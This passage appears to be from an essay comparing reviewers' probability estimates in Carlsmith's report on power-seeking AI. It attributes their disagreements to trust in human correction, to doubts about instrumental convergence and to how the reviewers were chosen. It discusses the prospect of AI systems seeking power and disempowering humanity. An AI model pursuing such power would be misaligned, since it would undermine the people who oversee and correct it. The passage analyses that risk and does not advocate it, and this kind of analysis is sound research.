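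Disagreement about the size of the target could produce some of this correlation, but probably not such large differences. In the first two-target model, someone who thought a narrow target 20 percent likely would put the probability that alignment is hard at 22 percent, and someone who thought it 80 percent likely would put it at 58 percent. If both then assumed that alignment was hard, they would put the probability of disempowerment at 19 and 28 percent, respectively. The reviewers' estimates range from 9 to 90 percent, even without Thorstad's. The model's inputs are invented, but a disagreement this wide suggests that the reviewers differ about something besides the number of safe goals.

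Trust in correction fits the reviewers' probabilities best. Soares and Kokotajlo expect people to respond badly to warnings, while Aschenbrenner and the anonymous engineer expect them to respond well. Trust in correction would also explain how the superforecasters could think alignment is hard and still give disempowerment only a 5 percent chance. Doubts about instrumental convergence help explain the two lowest complete sets of probabilities, Garfinkel's and Thorstad's. They explain less about Levinstein, who objected that humans aren't especially power-seeking but still gave an 80 percent chance of high-impact power-seeking by AIs.

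General scepticism about new technology explains the reviewers' probabilities less well. Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel and Wallace think APS systems are unlikely by 2070, but Thorstad puts the probability at 75 percent and the anonymous engineer puts it at 90 percent.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a larger project, found a similar split between forecasters who were concerned about AI and those who were sceptical. The questions that mattered most to the concerned group tended to be about alignment and research on it, while the sceptics cared more about the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AIs. Evidence about the width of the target might therefore do little to persuade the sceptics. Even if Aschenbrenner became certain that alignment was hard, his four-premise product would rise only to 6.5 percent, still lower than Carlsmith's.

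The reviewers are also not a random sample of informed people. Open Philanthropy chose them, and another reviewer, an economist, declined to make their review public in this form. Carlsmith added Lifland's review in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023, so the reviewers were not all judging AI at the same stage of development. Some reviewers had learned about the subject from each other or from the same writers.

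That last problem would remain in a larger group. Carlsmith told Soares that he saw little direct connection between how easy alignment is and how well people would respond to the danger. The best common cause he could think of was that Yudkowsky might be right about things in general. Someone who trusted Yudkowsky would tend to believe in fragile values, difficult alignment and an incompetent response. Their views on fragility would closely match their probabilities, even if none of those probabilities depended on fragility.
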